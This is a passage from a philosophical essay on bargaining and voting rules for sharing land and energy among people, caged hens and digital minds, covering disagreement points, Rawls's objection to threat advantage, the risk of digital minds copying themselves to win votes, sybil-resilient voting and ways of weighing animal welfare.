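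Suppose people and the digital mind each get nothing while they negotiate over 100 units, but people could leave with 40. Using the exit as the disagreement point gives people 70. On Binmore's analysis they get 50, because they wouldn't leave with 40 when they could stay and get 50. If they could leave with 70, they would get 70 on Binmore's analysis and 85 with the exit as the disagreement point. This distinction doesn't help the hens in the running case, because people keep the land and the hens stay in cages during the talks.

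In the same model, the more patient party gets more. The model raises each party's gain to the power of 1 divided by that party's discount rate, the rate at which a deal loses value over time. A digital mind that lives through years in a week of talks might be far less patient in calendar time. If its discount rate were ten times that of people and neither side got anything during the talks, it would get about 9 of the 100 units. Its speed could therefore weaken its bargaining position, although it strengthens its claim under the sum rule.

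There are at least four candidates for the disagreement point:

- The status quo is easy to observe and exists for every party that is already alive or running. It also carries all past treatment into the new agreement.
- Isolation is what each party would have without the others. People would lose some eggs and some computing. A flock bred for farms might not survive on its own, and a digital mind doesn't run at all if nobody supplies its electricity.
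- Conflict is what each party gets if all of them carry out their most effective threats.
- Equal division gives each party the same share of land and energy, which it can then trade.

Isolation is hard to apply to hens because it can mean two things. If people abandoned the hens today, the hens might starve. If people had never kept hens, this flock would not exist, and many philosophers doubt that never existing is better or worse for anyone. Bargaining rules still require a disagreement utility for the hens. Setting it at 0, instead of the −60 of life in a cage, would raise their share from 0 to 30 if people's disagreement utility stayed at 40.

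Conflict is easier to define, and worse for dependent parties. Suppose people could threaten to cut the hens' food, which would lower the hens' disagreement utility from −60 to −100 and people's from 40 to 30, because they would lose eggs. The formula would then give people 115 and the hens −15, so people gain 15 from the threat without having to carry it out. The hens have nothing to threaten in return, but the digital mind might if people had come to rely on it to run something like a power grid.

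Equal division protects parties that have no power, but it assumes much of what the bargain was supposed to settle. If each party starts with 50 of the 100 units, nothing is left to bargain over. Binmore notes that when there are several goods, trading from an equal division at market prices leaves no party preferring another's bundle. He objects that one party may still benefit far more from its bundle than another does. A hen would also need a guardian to trade her share of the energy, and someone would have to decide whether a flock gets one share or a thousand.

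So the status quo and conflict are the easiest disagreement points to define for dependent beings, but they also leave those beings worst off. The other two are better for hens, but one first requires a judgement about the value of not existing, and the other a judgement about who is entitled to a share.

### Two musicians in adjoining flats

Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) gives a standard example of unequal starting points. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next door and can hear each other play. Each would most like to play alone. Matthew prefers the din of both playing at once to silence, but Luke does not. Braithwaite's proposed division of the evenings gives Matthew 26 for every 17 of Luke's.

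Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, describes the method. It first measures how far each combination of playing and keeping quiet favours one man over the other. Next, it treats that relative advantage as the prize in a contest where one man's gain is the other's loss, and finds the result when both compete as well as they can. Finally, it looks for the best arrangement for both men that keeps the relative advantage at that level.

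This requires a common unit of utility. Braithwaite assumed that each man benefits equally from switching from his most cautious strategy to its opposite while the other stays cautious. He defends this assumption with the geometry of a parabola, which Suppes doubts would persuade the two bachelors.

Nash's rule can give almost the same division, as an example with invented ratings shows. Suppose each man rates an evening of playing alone at 100 and an evening of listening to the other at 0, and that both play every night if they reach no agreement. If Matthew rates an evening when both play at 20 and Luke rates it at 0, Matthew plays alone on 60% of evenings, which is close to 26 out of 43.

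Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the din less. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness", he wrote. He imagined a case in which Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin at the same time. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. In the invented numbers, Matthew now rates the din at 100, so he has nothing to gain from an agreement and gets every evening.

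Rawls thought Braithwaite went wrong by taking the men's preferences and positions as given and starting from the particular dispute. In his own account, the parties first agree on principles for judging complaints, and those principles will also bind them in disputes they can't foresee. Matthew might then hesitate to propose a rule that rewards whoever tolerates noise best, since in his next dispute he may be the one who needs quiet. Rawls compared this to designing a practice in which one's enemy will assign one's place. He did not object to game theory as mathematics or as a description of how egoists behave.

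In a later book, also called *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls argued that the conditions for a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society. Otsuka (2025) quotes the passage, which concerns free and equal persons, in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Applied to hens, the same reasoning would rule out a disagreement point that reflects centuries of breeding and confinement. But Rawls's 1958 account assumes that the parties are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others, so his objection to threat advantage is easier to extend to hens than the procedure he proposed instead.

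### The contractarian defence of bargaining power

Contractarians hold that moral rules must be ones that self-interested parties would have reason to accept. Someone who does well without an agreement has no reason to accept one that leaves them worse off, so contractarians think a theory of justice can't ignore the disagreement point, though they disagree about how to describe it.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) removes some of the effects of power from the starting point by counting only what the parties could have acquired without taking advantage of one another. In the land example, this would exclude both the hens' suffering in the cages and whatever people gain from keeping them there. If the disagreement utilities changed from 40 and −60 to 30 and 0, people would get 65 and the hens 35. However, Gauthier's restriction protects only those who take part in the co-operation,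 and hens may not qualify.

From that starting point, each party claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the start. Each then gives up part of its claim, and Gauthier measures the concession as a fraction:

concession = (claim − result) / (claim − starting point)

Gauthier's principle is to make the largest concession as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement. In the earlier case where a law forbids agreements that leave the hens below zero, people claim 100 and accept 80, while the hens claim 60 and accept 20. Both give up a third of what they could have gained. Gauthier argued that equally rational bargainers would not expect each other to make larger concessions than they would make themselves.

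Binmore rejects much of this. He thinks Gauthier uses "concession" first for the fraction and then for a sacrifice that someone decides to make, and that Gauthier's argument works only if these are the same. He also finds Gauthier's starting point for bargaining ad hoc, because he thinks the situation should determine it. He agrees with Gauthier that threats nobody would carry out don't count, but points out that a credible threat can affect the agreement even if nobody ever has to carry it out.

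Binmore defends Nash's rule only as a prediction of what self-interested bargainers would do, whether or not anyone likes the result. He says it has no merit as an ethical concept, because ethics requires comparisons between people and the rule excludes such comparisons. He also insists that, without an outside enforcer, an agreement lasts only if keeping it is in each party's interest. He still wants to reach an egalitarian conclusion close to Rawls's, so he has the parties bargain without knowing which of them they will turn out to be, with an even chance of each role.

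This answers part of Rawls's objection, which was about what would be fair. Binmore asks which agreements could last, and a fair division of the evenings would be of little use to Luke if Matthew ignored it. But the need for stability does less to justify unequal shares when the weaker party could never disrupt the agreement. Hens can't break a bargain however little it gives them, so almost any treatment of them would be stable, and stability gives people no reason to choose one that is worse for the hens.

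### Must powerful parties get a larger share?

Shulman and Bostrom's dilemma between an equal say and weights based on power, discussed earlier, depends on the same issue. They add that one advantage of power-based weights is that super-beneficiaries could not dominate beyond their actual bargaining strength. But such weights would not guide parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power.

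The dilemma is less sharp than it seems, because a party can have a reason to join without getting a share that grows with its power. Suppose people would have 40 without an agreement and the hens −60. An equal split of the 100 units gives people 50, which is better for them than no deal, even though Nash's rule would give them 100. If people had 70 without an agreement, they would reject an equal split but have a reason to accept slightly more than 70, which would leave the hens almost 30. Nash's rule would give people 115 and leave the hens at −15. One can therefore treat the disagreement point as a minimum for each party and use some other standard of fairness to choose among the agreements above it.

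The weakness of this approach is that powerful parties may hold out for more than the floor. If people refuse the equal split in the first case, they lose only 10, while the hens lose 110. A government could impose the split, but then its power, rather than the agreement, would protect the hens.

### When each party insists on its own fair rule

Parties can also fail to agree when they all want to be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this with AI agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They worried that companies might separately train agents to negotiate for them, and that the agents might follow incompatible ideas of fairness.

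In their simplest game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The sum rule favours Bach, with a total of 5 against 4. The minimum rule favours Stravinsky. The product rule favours tossing a coin that both players can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 against 4 for either composer alone. All three rules are impartial, but if one player follows the sum rule and the other follows the minimum rule, both get nothing.

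The experiments used a repeated version of this game and a game in which agents collect coins on a grid, with payoffs that made the fair outcome debatable. For comparison, they included a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to co-operate. One training method taught agents to take account of how the other agent learns. The other was a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent pursues the outcome that is best under its fairness rule and punishes a partner that departs from it. Some tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, and others also gave weight to equality.

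Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had trained separately. In the games with one obvious way to co-operate, these pairs usually co-operated. In the other two games, pairs with the same fairness rule did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different rules did much worse. In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different fairness rule for cheating and punished the partner.

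To address this, the researchers gave agents a set of acceptable rules instead of a single one. An agent that notices its partner following a different fairness rule picks again from its own set, and it punishes only real cheating. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, co-operation then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts both the sum rule and the more equal rule ends up following the equal rule whenever its partner accepts nothing else.

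Stubbornness thus becomes a source of bargaining power, and parties with a good disagreement point lose least by it if talks fail. In the original three-plan example, people lose only 1 if they refuse the server plan and no agreement follows, while the digital mind loses 4 if it refuses the barn plan. People therefore risk less by insisting on the product rule than the digital mind does by insisting on the sum. These experiments used small games with two players who knew each other's payoffs. Real parties would also have to find out what the others want, which could make it harder to tell a different view of fairness from cheating.

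### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

If most people found one rule fairer than the others, parties might at least be able to start from that rule. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people favour the sum or the product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department was considering three proposals, each with different benefits for three equal-sized groups. The benefits were shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or extra years of life. Participants chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

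In one case, one proposal cuts the cost of a visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first gives a larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second gives a larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

To find such cases, the researchers generated every combination of three proposals in which each benefit was 1, 51 or 101, which gave 19,657 scenarios after they removed duplicates. In 162 of these, the proposal with the highest sum was different from the one with the highest product. The main experiment used 18 of the 162, each in four contexts, with three participants answering each version. Some participants saw bar charts in which the largest area marked the proposal with the highest sum. Others saw boxes in which the largest volume marked the proposal with the highest product. The rest saw either both kinds of chart or only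 the numbers.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area (suggests the sum) | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume (suggests the product) | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

Random guessing would have given each proposal about a third of the answers. The product won in every condition, including the one whose charts were designed to suggest the sum. Its lead was smaller without charts, but those participants also seemed to find the task harder. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, only 42% of answers without charts matched it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

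People might prefer the product only because they dislike inequality, so Moore and colleagues also tested a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal results. Whatever the size of the penalty, participants preferred the product's proposal when the two rules disagreed. They also preferred it to the minimum rule's proposal. In a parallel test, the language model GPT-4 also favoured the product over the sum. When those two rules agreed, GPT-4 was less consistent than people, doing no better than chance in most of the main test's conditions.

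The choice between the sum and the product may seldom matter in practice. The two rules gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%, in a collection of moral dilemmas that other researchers had built. When Moore and colleagues drew benefits at random from 1 to 101, however, the verdicts differed in 17% of cases.

All the groups in these scenarios were human, and their benefits came in shared units such as dollars or days, so participants didn't have to compare unlike kinds of welfare. The researchers set the disagreement point at 1 for every group. Participants therefore endorsed the product rule for parties that start from equal positions, the case in which it doesn't reward threats. Their answers don't show whether they would accept the rule for parties that start from very different positions, as when it gives people 100 and caged hens 0.

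## What happens when one party is far more numerous or can copy itself?

The groups in that experiment were all the same size, and the running case has so far treated people, the flock and the digital mind as one party each. If each group is one party, anonymity requires only that people as a whole could trade places with the hens as a whole without changing the result. If every individual is a party, the same must hold for any one person and any one hen or digital mind. Anonymity doesn't determine which reading is right, but the choice determines how much a group's size counts.

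### How headcount becomes a weight

Suppose *n* people all have utility *u* under some plan, and *m* digital minds all have utility *v*. Adding up the individuals gives

*n* × *u* + *m* × *v*

so the headcounts take the place of the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Under the product rule they become powers, because the people's gain appears in the product *n* times and the digital minds' gain *m* times. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connected unequal bargaining weights with copied players in this way. A rule that never mentions kinds of party can therefore still give each kind a weight equal to its number.

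Suppose 1,000 people share the energy with 10 digital minds. The people all prefer the barn plan and the digital minds all prefer the server plan, so the barn plan wins a majority vote by 1,000 to 10. Then each digital mind makes 999 copies of itself, and the server plan wins by 10,000 to 1,000. Seven doublings, to 1,280 digital minds, would have been enough to win the vote. If everyone gets an equal share of the energy, the increase to 10,000 digital minds cuts the people's combined share from 99% to 9%.

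Other rules respond differently. The table keeps the assumptions of the 10-to-1 split, with each digital mind ten times as efficient as each person.

| Rule | People's energy with 10 digital minds | People's energy with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal energy per head | 99% | 9% |
| Product | 99% | 9% |
| Minimum | 99.9% | 50% |
| Sum | 0% | 0% |

Copying makes no difference under the sum rule, because the digital minds already had all the energy and each unit produces the same total welfare however many of them share it. Under the minimum rule, their efficiency reduces the effect of copying, since each copy needs only a tenth of a person's energy to be as well off.

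Whether a digital mind gains by copying itself depends on what it wants. If energy is divided equally, copying raises the combined share of the ten original minds and their copies from 1% to 91%, but each one gets only about an eleventh of what an original had before, so a mind that cares only about its own share would lose. A mind that wants to advance a cause, such as the server plan, gains 999 votes for it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, copying it produces a population of agents that all want the same thing.

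### One person, one vote

Bostrom and Shulman suggest, very tentatively, that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. The suggestion appears in a list of propositions that they don't officially endorse.

A third option is to let the copies win. If 10,000 digital minds have lives of their own and outvote 1,000 people, a democrat might say this is how majority rule works. That argument is weaker when somebody made the minds in order to win the vote, because the power then belongs to whoever owns the hardware. Human parents could try to win votes by having children, but children take many years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents.

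The next table compares three remedies with the unmodified rule. The blocs split the votes equally between people and digital minds, and the limit allows each original mind one copy.

| Rule | People's share of the vote before copying | After copying | Weight of one digital mind after copying (a person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 99% | 9% | 1 |
| One vote per lineage | 99% | 99% | 1/1,000 |
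| Two equal blocs | 50% | 50% | 1/10 |
| Limit of one copy | 99% | 98% | 1 |

Giving each lineage one vote, shared by a mind and all its copies, favours people and any digital mind that doesn't copy itself. It disadvantages copies that have grown apart from their originals. It also treats copying differently from human reproduction, unless human families have to share a vote too. Someone must also decide what counts as a copy. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *New in Draft*, a post on the moral puzzles of unhumanlike AI, that exact duplication is one end of a continuum of ways to create an AI. A maker who wanted more votes could vary each new mind just enough for it to count as a new lineage.

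Which group fixed blocs favour depends on how many members each group has. They favour the digital minds at the start, when each has 100 times a person's weight, but after the copying they favour people, who each have ten times a copy's weight. Copying still gives an advantage inside a bloc, since one digital mind that turned itself into 1,000 while the other nine stayed single would control 99% of the digital votes. The hens would need a bloc too, and the parties would have to agree on its size before they had a rule for reaching agreement.

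A limit on reproduction keeps every vote equal and favours whoever has the majority when it takes effect. The minds it prevents never exist, so none of them can complain, though a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare may regret losing them. Bostrom and Shulman also argue for regulating copying on the grounds that firms and states may lack the sympathies of parents and might create minds whose lives aren't good enough. Enforcement would be intrusive, because society would have to monitor what happens inside privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass-replication might get less political power than similar minds, to make such copying less attractive. This would penalise a copy for something its maker did. They defend the idea by separating moral status from treatment, so that two minds can matter equally and still have different legal rights.

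One could also withhold the vote altogether. *Personhood for digital minds is good*, a forum post, proposes letting digital minds take part in markets, and perhaps lobby officials as corporations do, but not yet vote, because nobody has the tools to deal with copied voters. In a market, copying doesn't multiply influence directly, because a mind that copies itself has to divide its money. But the copies can all earn money, and people who can vote would still make the laws they earn it under.

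### Rules that give no reason to vote twice

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem on the internet, where one person can open many accounts. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) calls a rule false-name-proof if no one benefits from using more than one identity. Majority rule fails this test. If one voter prefers A and two prefer B, the first voter can invent two more voters and win three to two.

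Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule for two options that is false-name-proof, meaning that no voter gains by voting again under another name. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. Suppose a voter wants A. If nobody else votes for B, her single vote makes A win. If others have voted for both, the coin decides whatever she does. If others have voted only for B, her first vote for A leads to a coin toss and a second changes nothing. The drawback is that when 100 voters want A and one wants B, each option still has a 50% chance. Conitzer and Yokoo report that this is, in a sense, the best that any false-name-proof rule can do. With more than two options, the best rule is even worse, because it draws two of them at random, ignoring the votes, and then applies the two-option rule to that pair.

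In the copying example, a false-name-proof rule favours whichever side is smaller. Majority rule would certainly defeat the 10 digital minds' server plan before the copying and the 1,000 people's barn plan after it, whereas the false-name-proof rule gives each plan an even chance in both cases. Letting one randomly drawn voter decide would allow the digital minds to raise their chance from 1% to 91% by copying themselves, though it seems like a fairer lottery.

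The negative result assumes that extra votes are free. If each one costs the voter something, there is a false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options, and its chance of picking the majority's choice approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Copies of a digital mind are not free, because they need hardware and energy. Whether that cost would deter anyone depends on the stakes. If the vote decided who controls the whole energy supply, winning might be worth many times the cost of the copies.

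A society could instead check identities. In Conitzer (2007), *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, the organiser checks whether certain groups of votes came from different agents and discards some of the votes if they didn't. Votes per lineage would work in much the same way, with shared origin as the test. Some existing checks would exclude too many voters. A CAPTCHA, for instance, is meant to let people in and keep computers out, so a working one would exclude the original digital minds along with their copies.

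### Using the status quo as protection

Another approach is to accept that some fake voters will get in and to make change harder. It builds on *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon 2017), which argues that every vote should include the status quo as an option. Otherwise whoever draws up the list of options can exclude it. In an example the paper takes from an earlier author, four of nine voters rank proposal *c* first, three rank *a* first and two rank *b* first. Proposal *c* wins the most first places, but the other five voters all prefer the status quo to *c*.

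In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) study voting when some voters may be sybils, the field's term for fake or duplicate identities. They want a voting rule to have safety, which means sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness, which means the genuine voters can change it even if the sybils object.

Let *s* be the share of sybils in the electorate. In the worst case for safety, all of them vote for a proposal. If it also has the support of half the genuine voters, its share of the vote is

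*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2 + *s*/2

so a proposal that gets more than this must have a majority of the genuine voters behind it. The rule therefore requires a simple majority plus half the sybil share. If a fifth of the voters are fake, for example, a proposal needs more than 60%. In the worst case for liveness, all the sybils vote against change, and the most that genuine voters can muster is 1 − *s*. This exceeds 1/2 + *s*/2 only if *s* is below one third. Above that point the sybils have a veto, although they still can't force a change. For choices along a scale, such as an interest rate, the paper's rule ignores enough of the most extreme votes to get a similar guarantee.

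This rule avoids the coin toss by favouring the status quo, whereas Conitzer and Yokoo treated the options equally. It therefore helps whoever benefits from the status quo. In the running case, people hold the land, so the rule protects them if digital minds vote to take it. It would also protect digital minds if they had secured most of the land before anyone adopted the rule. It works against hens, who need change most. If a fifth of the electorate is fake and 59% of all voters want to abolish cages, the cages stay. This holds even if every fake voter supported the cages, which would mean that almost three quarters of the genuine voters wanted them gone.

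Low turnout makes the problem worse for hens. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022) add virtual votes for the status quo to guard against sybils when many genuine voters don't vote, and they measure the resulting trade-off between safety and liveness. This is sensible if absent voters are mostly content with the status quo, but hens never vote, and the virtual votes would favour keeping them in cages.

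If the copies in the copying example are treated as sybils, the rule lets the 1,010 original voters make changes only while there are fewer than 505 copies. With 9,990 copies, the sybil share is 91% and a proposal needs more than 95% of the vote. The copies can't take the people's energy by themselves, but they can block any change the people want.

### Is a copy a fake voter?

That calculation treated the copies as fakes. A fake account has no interests of its own, so counting it means counting the person behind it twice. But a copy of a digital mind with welfare seems to be a second being. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person, Shriya-1, who duplicates herself. One Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays home with a newborn, and the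 two soon diverge. He argues that if the first deserves rights, the second seems to deserve similar ones, since nobody would want people to create oppressed duplicates of themselves.

A copy has interests of its own, which a fake account does not, so a rule that adds up welfare has no obvious ground for leaving it out. Voting is harder to settle. A vote protects the copy's interests, but it also gives power over others, and the original mind chose how much of that power to create when it decided how many copies to make. On the day of the copying, 1,000 identical minds will vote exactly as the original would have, which raises the same objection as fake accounts, that one voter's view is counted many times. This objection weakens if the copies' views diverge, and after ten years apart they may disagree about most things.

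Copies could receive full welfare protection at once but a vote only after a delay or once they have diverged. This would treat them somewhat like children and weaken the incentive to copy before an election. Patient minds could still make copies well in advance, so in the long run people would need one of the other remedies too.

### The ants

Some parties are already numerous enough that they could dominate without copying themselves. The philosopher Adrià Moret has proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what all sentient beings, not only humans, would want after reflection. A critic objected in an online discussion that there are about 20 quadrillion ants. If ants are sentient and each counts as much as a person, they outweigh humanity by a factor of more than a million, and human wishes would barely affect the result.

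The critic then pointed out that the resources that support one person could support roughly ten million ants. Unless a human counts for about ten million times as much as an ant, the critic argued, an AI that follows the rule would let humans die out in favour of more ants.

The first objection concerns ants that exist now, and it applies to any rule that adds up individuals with equal weights. With about 8 billion people alive, humans would outweigh all the ants only if the average ant counted for less than one 2.5-millionth of a person. The second objection applies only if the rule also counts ants that wouldn't exist unless the AI made room for them. A rule that counts only existing parties gives no reason to breed more ants, though it might still let the present ones take over.

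Moret would give equal consideration to equal interests and multiply the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient, so an ant would not automatically weigh as much as a person. But if an ant has a 10% chance of being sentient and its interests are a thousandth as strong as a person's, it weighs one ten-thousandth as much, and ants together still outweigh humans by 250 to 1. The critic also asked what would happen if biologists proved that dust mites are sentient, which would remove the discount for doubt.

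Moret mainly replies that the AI would follow extrapolated wishes, which may differ greatly from present ones. Ants that could reflect might want the AI to raise them to a superhuman level instead of filling the world with more ants. The AI would also look for the result that best reconciles everyone's wishes, so it would cause human extinction only if no other result respected more of them. Moret thinks extinction is unlikely but not impossible. He says the exchange made him less confident that anyone should carry out the proposal, though he had argued only that there are strong reasons for it, which other reasons might outweigh.

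The reply shows that the number of ants alone doesn't imply a world of ants. But there would still be 20 quadrillion of them, and giving them superhuman minds might make matters worse, since they would probably want far more resources than ordinary ants do.

The critic considered giving each species an equal weight and dividing it among its members, which is a version of fixed blocs. Another suggestion was to make weight proportional to body size or resource needs. The critic admitted that people would choose such formulas because they work and justify them afterwards. The formulas also wouldn't help with another case from the discussion, in which a vast civilisation of aliens mildly dislikes our existence. If there are enough aliens, their distaste adds up to more than our wish to live. Lower weights for simpler beings can't solve this, because each alien may be as complex as a person. A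 rule could ignore wishes about whether others exist, but it would then no longer count all preferences.

### When being numerous helps without a vote

A group's size can also affect how much its members get when the rules don't take numbers into account. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have modeled groups that settle into bargaining habits by trial and error. In their models, members of a minority can end up with less even though they have the same skills and preferences as the majority.

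In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) simulates agents of two types who meet at random and divide a resource of 10. Each agent demands 5, a low amount or a high amount, where the low and high amounts add up to 10 (for example, 4 and 6). If the two demands total 10 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each agent remembers its last few meetings with each type and, when it meets that type again, makes the demand that would have done best in those meetings. Eventually the two types settle into a convention in which either both demand 5 from each other, or one always demands the high amount and the other the low amount.

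The types learn at different speeds. In a population of 18 and 2, a minority agent meets the majority in about 95% of its encounters, while a majority agent meets the minority in only about 11%. Minority agents therefore adapt first, and early on, asking for little is often safest. If the other side makes the three demands equally often, asking for 4 always brings 4, asking for 5 brings 3.3 on average, and asking for 6 brings 2. Once the minority has learned to ask for little, the majority learns to ask for more. O'Connor compares this to the game of chicken, where a driver who throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

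With a low demand of 4.5, the larger type becomes more likely to get the high share as its part of the population grows, until this is nearly certain. The effect is strongest at this 5.5 to 4.5 split, where the minority loses little. It reverses when the low demand is 1 or 2. When the low demand is 2, asking for 2 brings 2, while asking for 8 brings 2.7 on average, so the minority does better at first by making the high demand. This reversed effect is weaker because most of those runs end in an equal split.

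Some realistic changes bring back the smaller group's disadvantage. If agents dislike risk, small but certain gains become more attractive, and the larger group does better even with a low demand of 2. A little initial hostility to strangers has a similar effect. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90%, making agents more likely to open with a high demand against an unfamiliar type raised the majority's chance of getting the better share from 20% to about 85%.

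Power can matter as well as numbers. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, apply such models to academic research and find that a partner with more to lose from a failed collaboration can also end up with less. LaCroix and O'Connor show that a few powerful individuals can shift the convention in favor of their whole group, even when most members of the two groups are alike. A small group with some powerful members might therefore avoid the disadvantage of being a minority.

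If the model carried over to the copying example, the 10 original digital minds would deal with people almost all the time and would learn to ask for little. After the copying, people would have to adapt instead. But in the model, numbers matter only because they affect how fast each group learns, and digital minds may learn at a different speed from people whatever their numbers. If copies shared their memories, each could learn from every other's dealings, and learning faster might put them at a disadvantage even as a majority. Their makers could avoid this by fixing their demands in advance, so that they couldn't back down.

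The agents in these models also have no laws, votes or alliances, and they never argue about what is fair. Most importantly, each agent can make a demand and refuse a bad offer. The ant critic estimates that domestic chickens outnumber humans by about three to one, but chickens can't do either of these things, so their numbers give them no advantage in this kind of bargaining.

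## How do parties fare whose preferences are hard to know?

Chickens can't make demands in a bargain or tell anyone what they would demand. Yet every rule described so far requires a column of numbers for the hens. The running case assumed these numbers, but for real hens somebody has to find them. People can give the hens weight only to the extent that people care about them, appoint a proxy to work out what the hens would want, or estimate the hens' own welfare and put it on the same scale as human welfare.

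### Hens as something people care about

Governments' cost-benefit analyses mostly ignore a policy's effects on animals or count them only by their value to people, according to *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025). Under the second approach, healthier pigs count because farmers pay less for veterinary treatment or because people like to know that animals live decently. People say in studies that they would pay more for animal welfare than they pay in shops, so an analyst who relies on surveys gives hens' welfare more weight than one who relies on purchases.

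The running case shows how much people would have to care about the hens to choose the pasture plan over the barn plan. Suppose that people and hens are the only parties, that these are the only two plans, and that the welfare numbers lie on a common scale. Suppose also that people add *c* times the hens' welfare to their own when they judge a plan. The barn plan is then worth 9 + 2*c* to them and the pasture plan 6 + 4*c*, so they choose pasture only if *c* is above 1.5, which means they care more about a gain for the hens than about an equal gain for themselves. If the hens' own welfare is also added to each total, the totals become 11 + 2*c* and 10 + 4*c*, and *c* only has to exceed 0.5.

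The second calculation counts the hens twice, once directly and once through people's concern for them. Economists usually criticise this, but most citizens seem to accept it. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 people in France. About 93% wanted public decisions to count animal suffering directly in some form, and most wanted it to count at least as much as an equal amount of human suffering. 83% said that if policy did count animals directly, it should count people's distress about animals as well.

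That distress is real, so leaving it out would understate the welfare at stake, but including it favours animals that people like. If each of 1,000 people minds a hen's pain a thousandth as much as the hen does, their concern doubles the weight of her pain, while an animal that nobody likes gets no extra weight. This is hard to reconcile with another result of the survey, that 88% wanted a cow's suffering and a chicken's to count equally.

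### A planner who answers only to people

Counting animals' welfare only insofar as people care about it also makes it harder to be fair to people. In *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021) model people who each consume a private good, such as money, and share a public good, the welfare of other species. Animal welfare is a public good because one person's pleasure in well-kept hens doesn't leave less for anyone else. They prove that a planner can't always both favor equality among people and respect the preferences that all of them share.

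In an invented example, Ann would pay 4 units of money to move the hens from cages to pasture, and Ben would pay 1.

| Situation | Hens | Ann's money | Ben's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pasture | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | Pasture | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | Cages | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | Cages | 14 | 13 |

A planner who values equality prefers situation 2 to situation 1, because the change moves a unit of money from Ben, who has more, to Ann. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between situations 2 and 3, since the extra money in situation 3 (4 units for Ann, 1 for Ben) makes up for the cages. If the planner also respects the preferences they share, she must be indifferent too. She prefers situation 4 to situation 3, because Ann has more money in situation 3 and the change moves a unit from her to Ben. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between situations 4 and 1, so the planner must be as well. Her ranking is therefore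 circular, because 2 is better than 1, 1 is as good as 4, 4 is better than 3, and 3 is as good as 2.

The circle arises because money leaves out what the hens' condition is worth to each person. Ben is richer when the hens are at pasture, and Ann is richer when they are in cages. Helping the poorer person therefore means helping Ann in the first case and Ben in the second, although both see the two cases as equivalent.

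Economists already knew of a similar conflict over private goods. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) considered a very cautious egalitarian principle, which approves a transfer only if the giver has at least as much of every good as the recipient, both before and after. Even this principle conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences whenever two people have different tastes. If the total supply of goods is fixed, the conflict disappears for two people but returns for three. Putting one principle first and using the other to settle the remaining cases doesn't help, because the rankings still form a cycle.

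Fleurbaey and Van der Linden suggest a fix that favours the hens. The planner respects unanimous preferences only when doing so doesn't lower the welfare of other species. She can still say that situation 2 is at least as good as situation 3, and situation 1 at least as good as situation 4, because the hens do better in 2 than in 3 and better in 1 than in 4. She can no longer use people's indifference to argue for the cages. The resulting ranking is consistent, with 2 first, then 1, 4 and 3.

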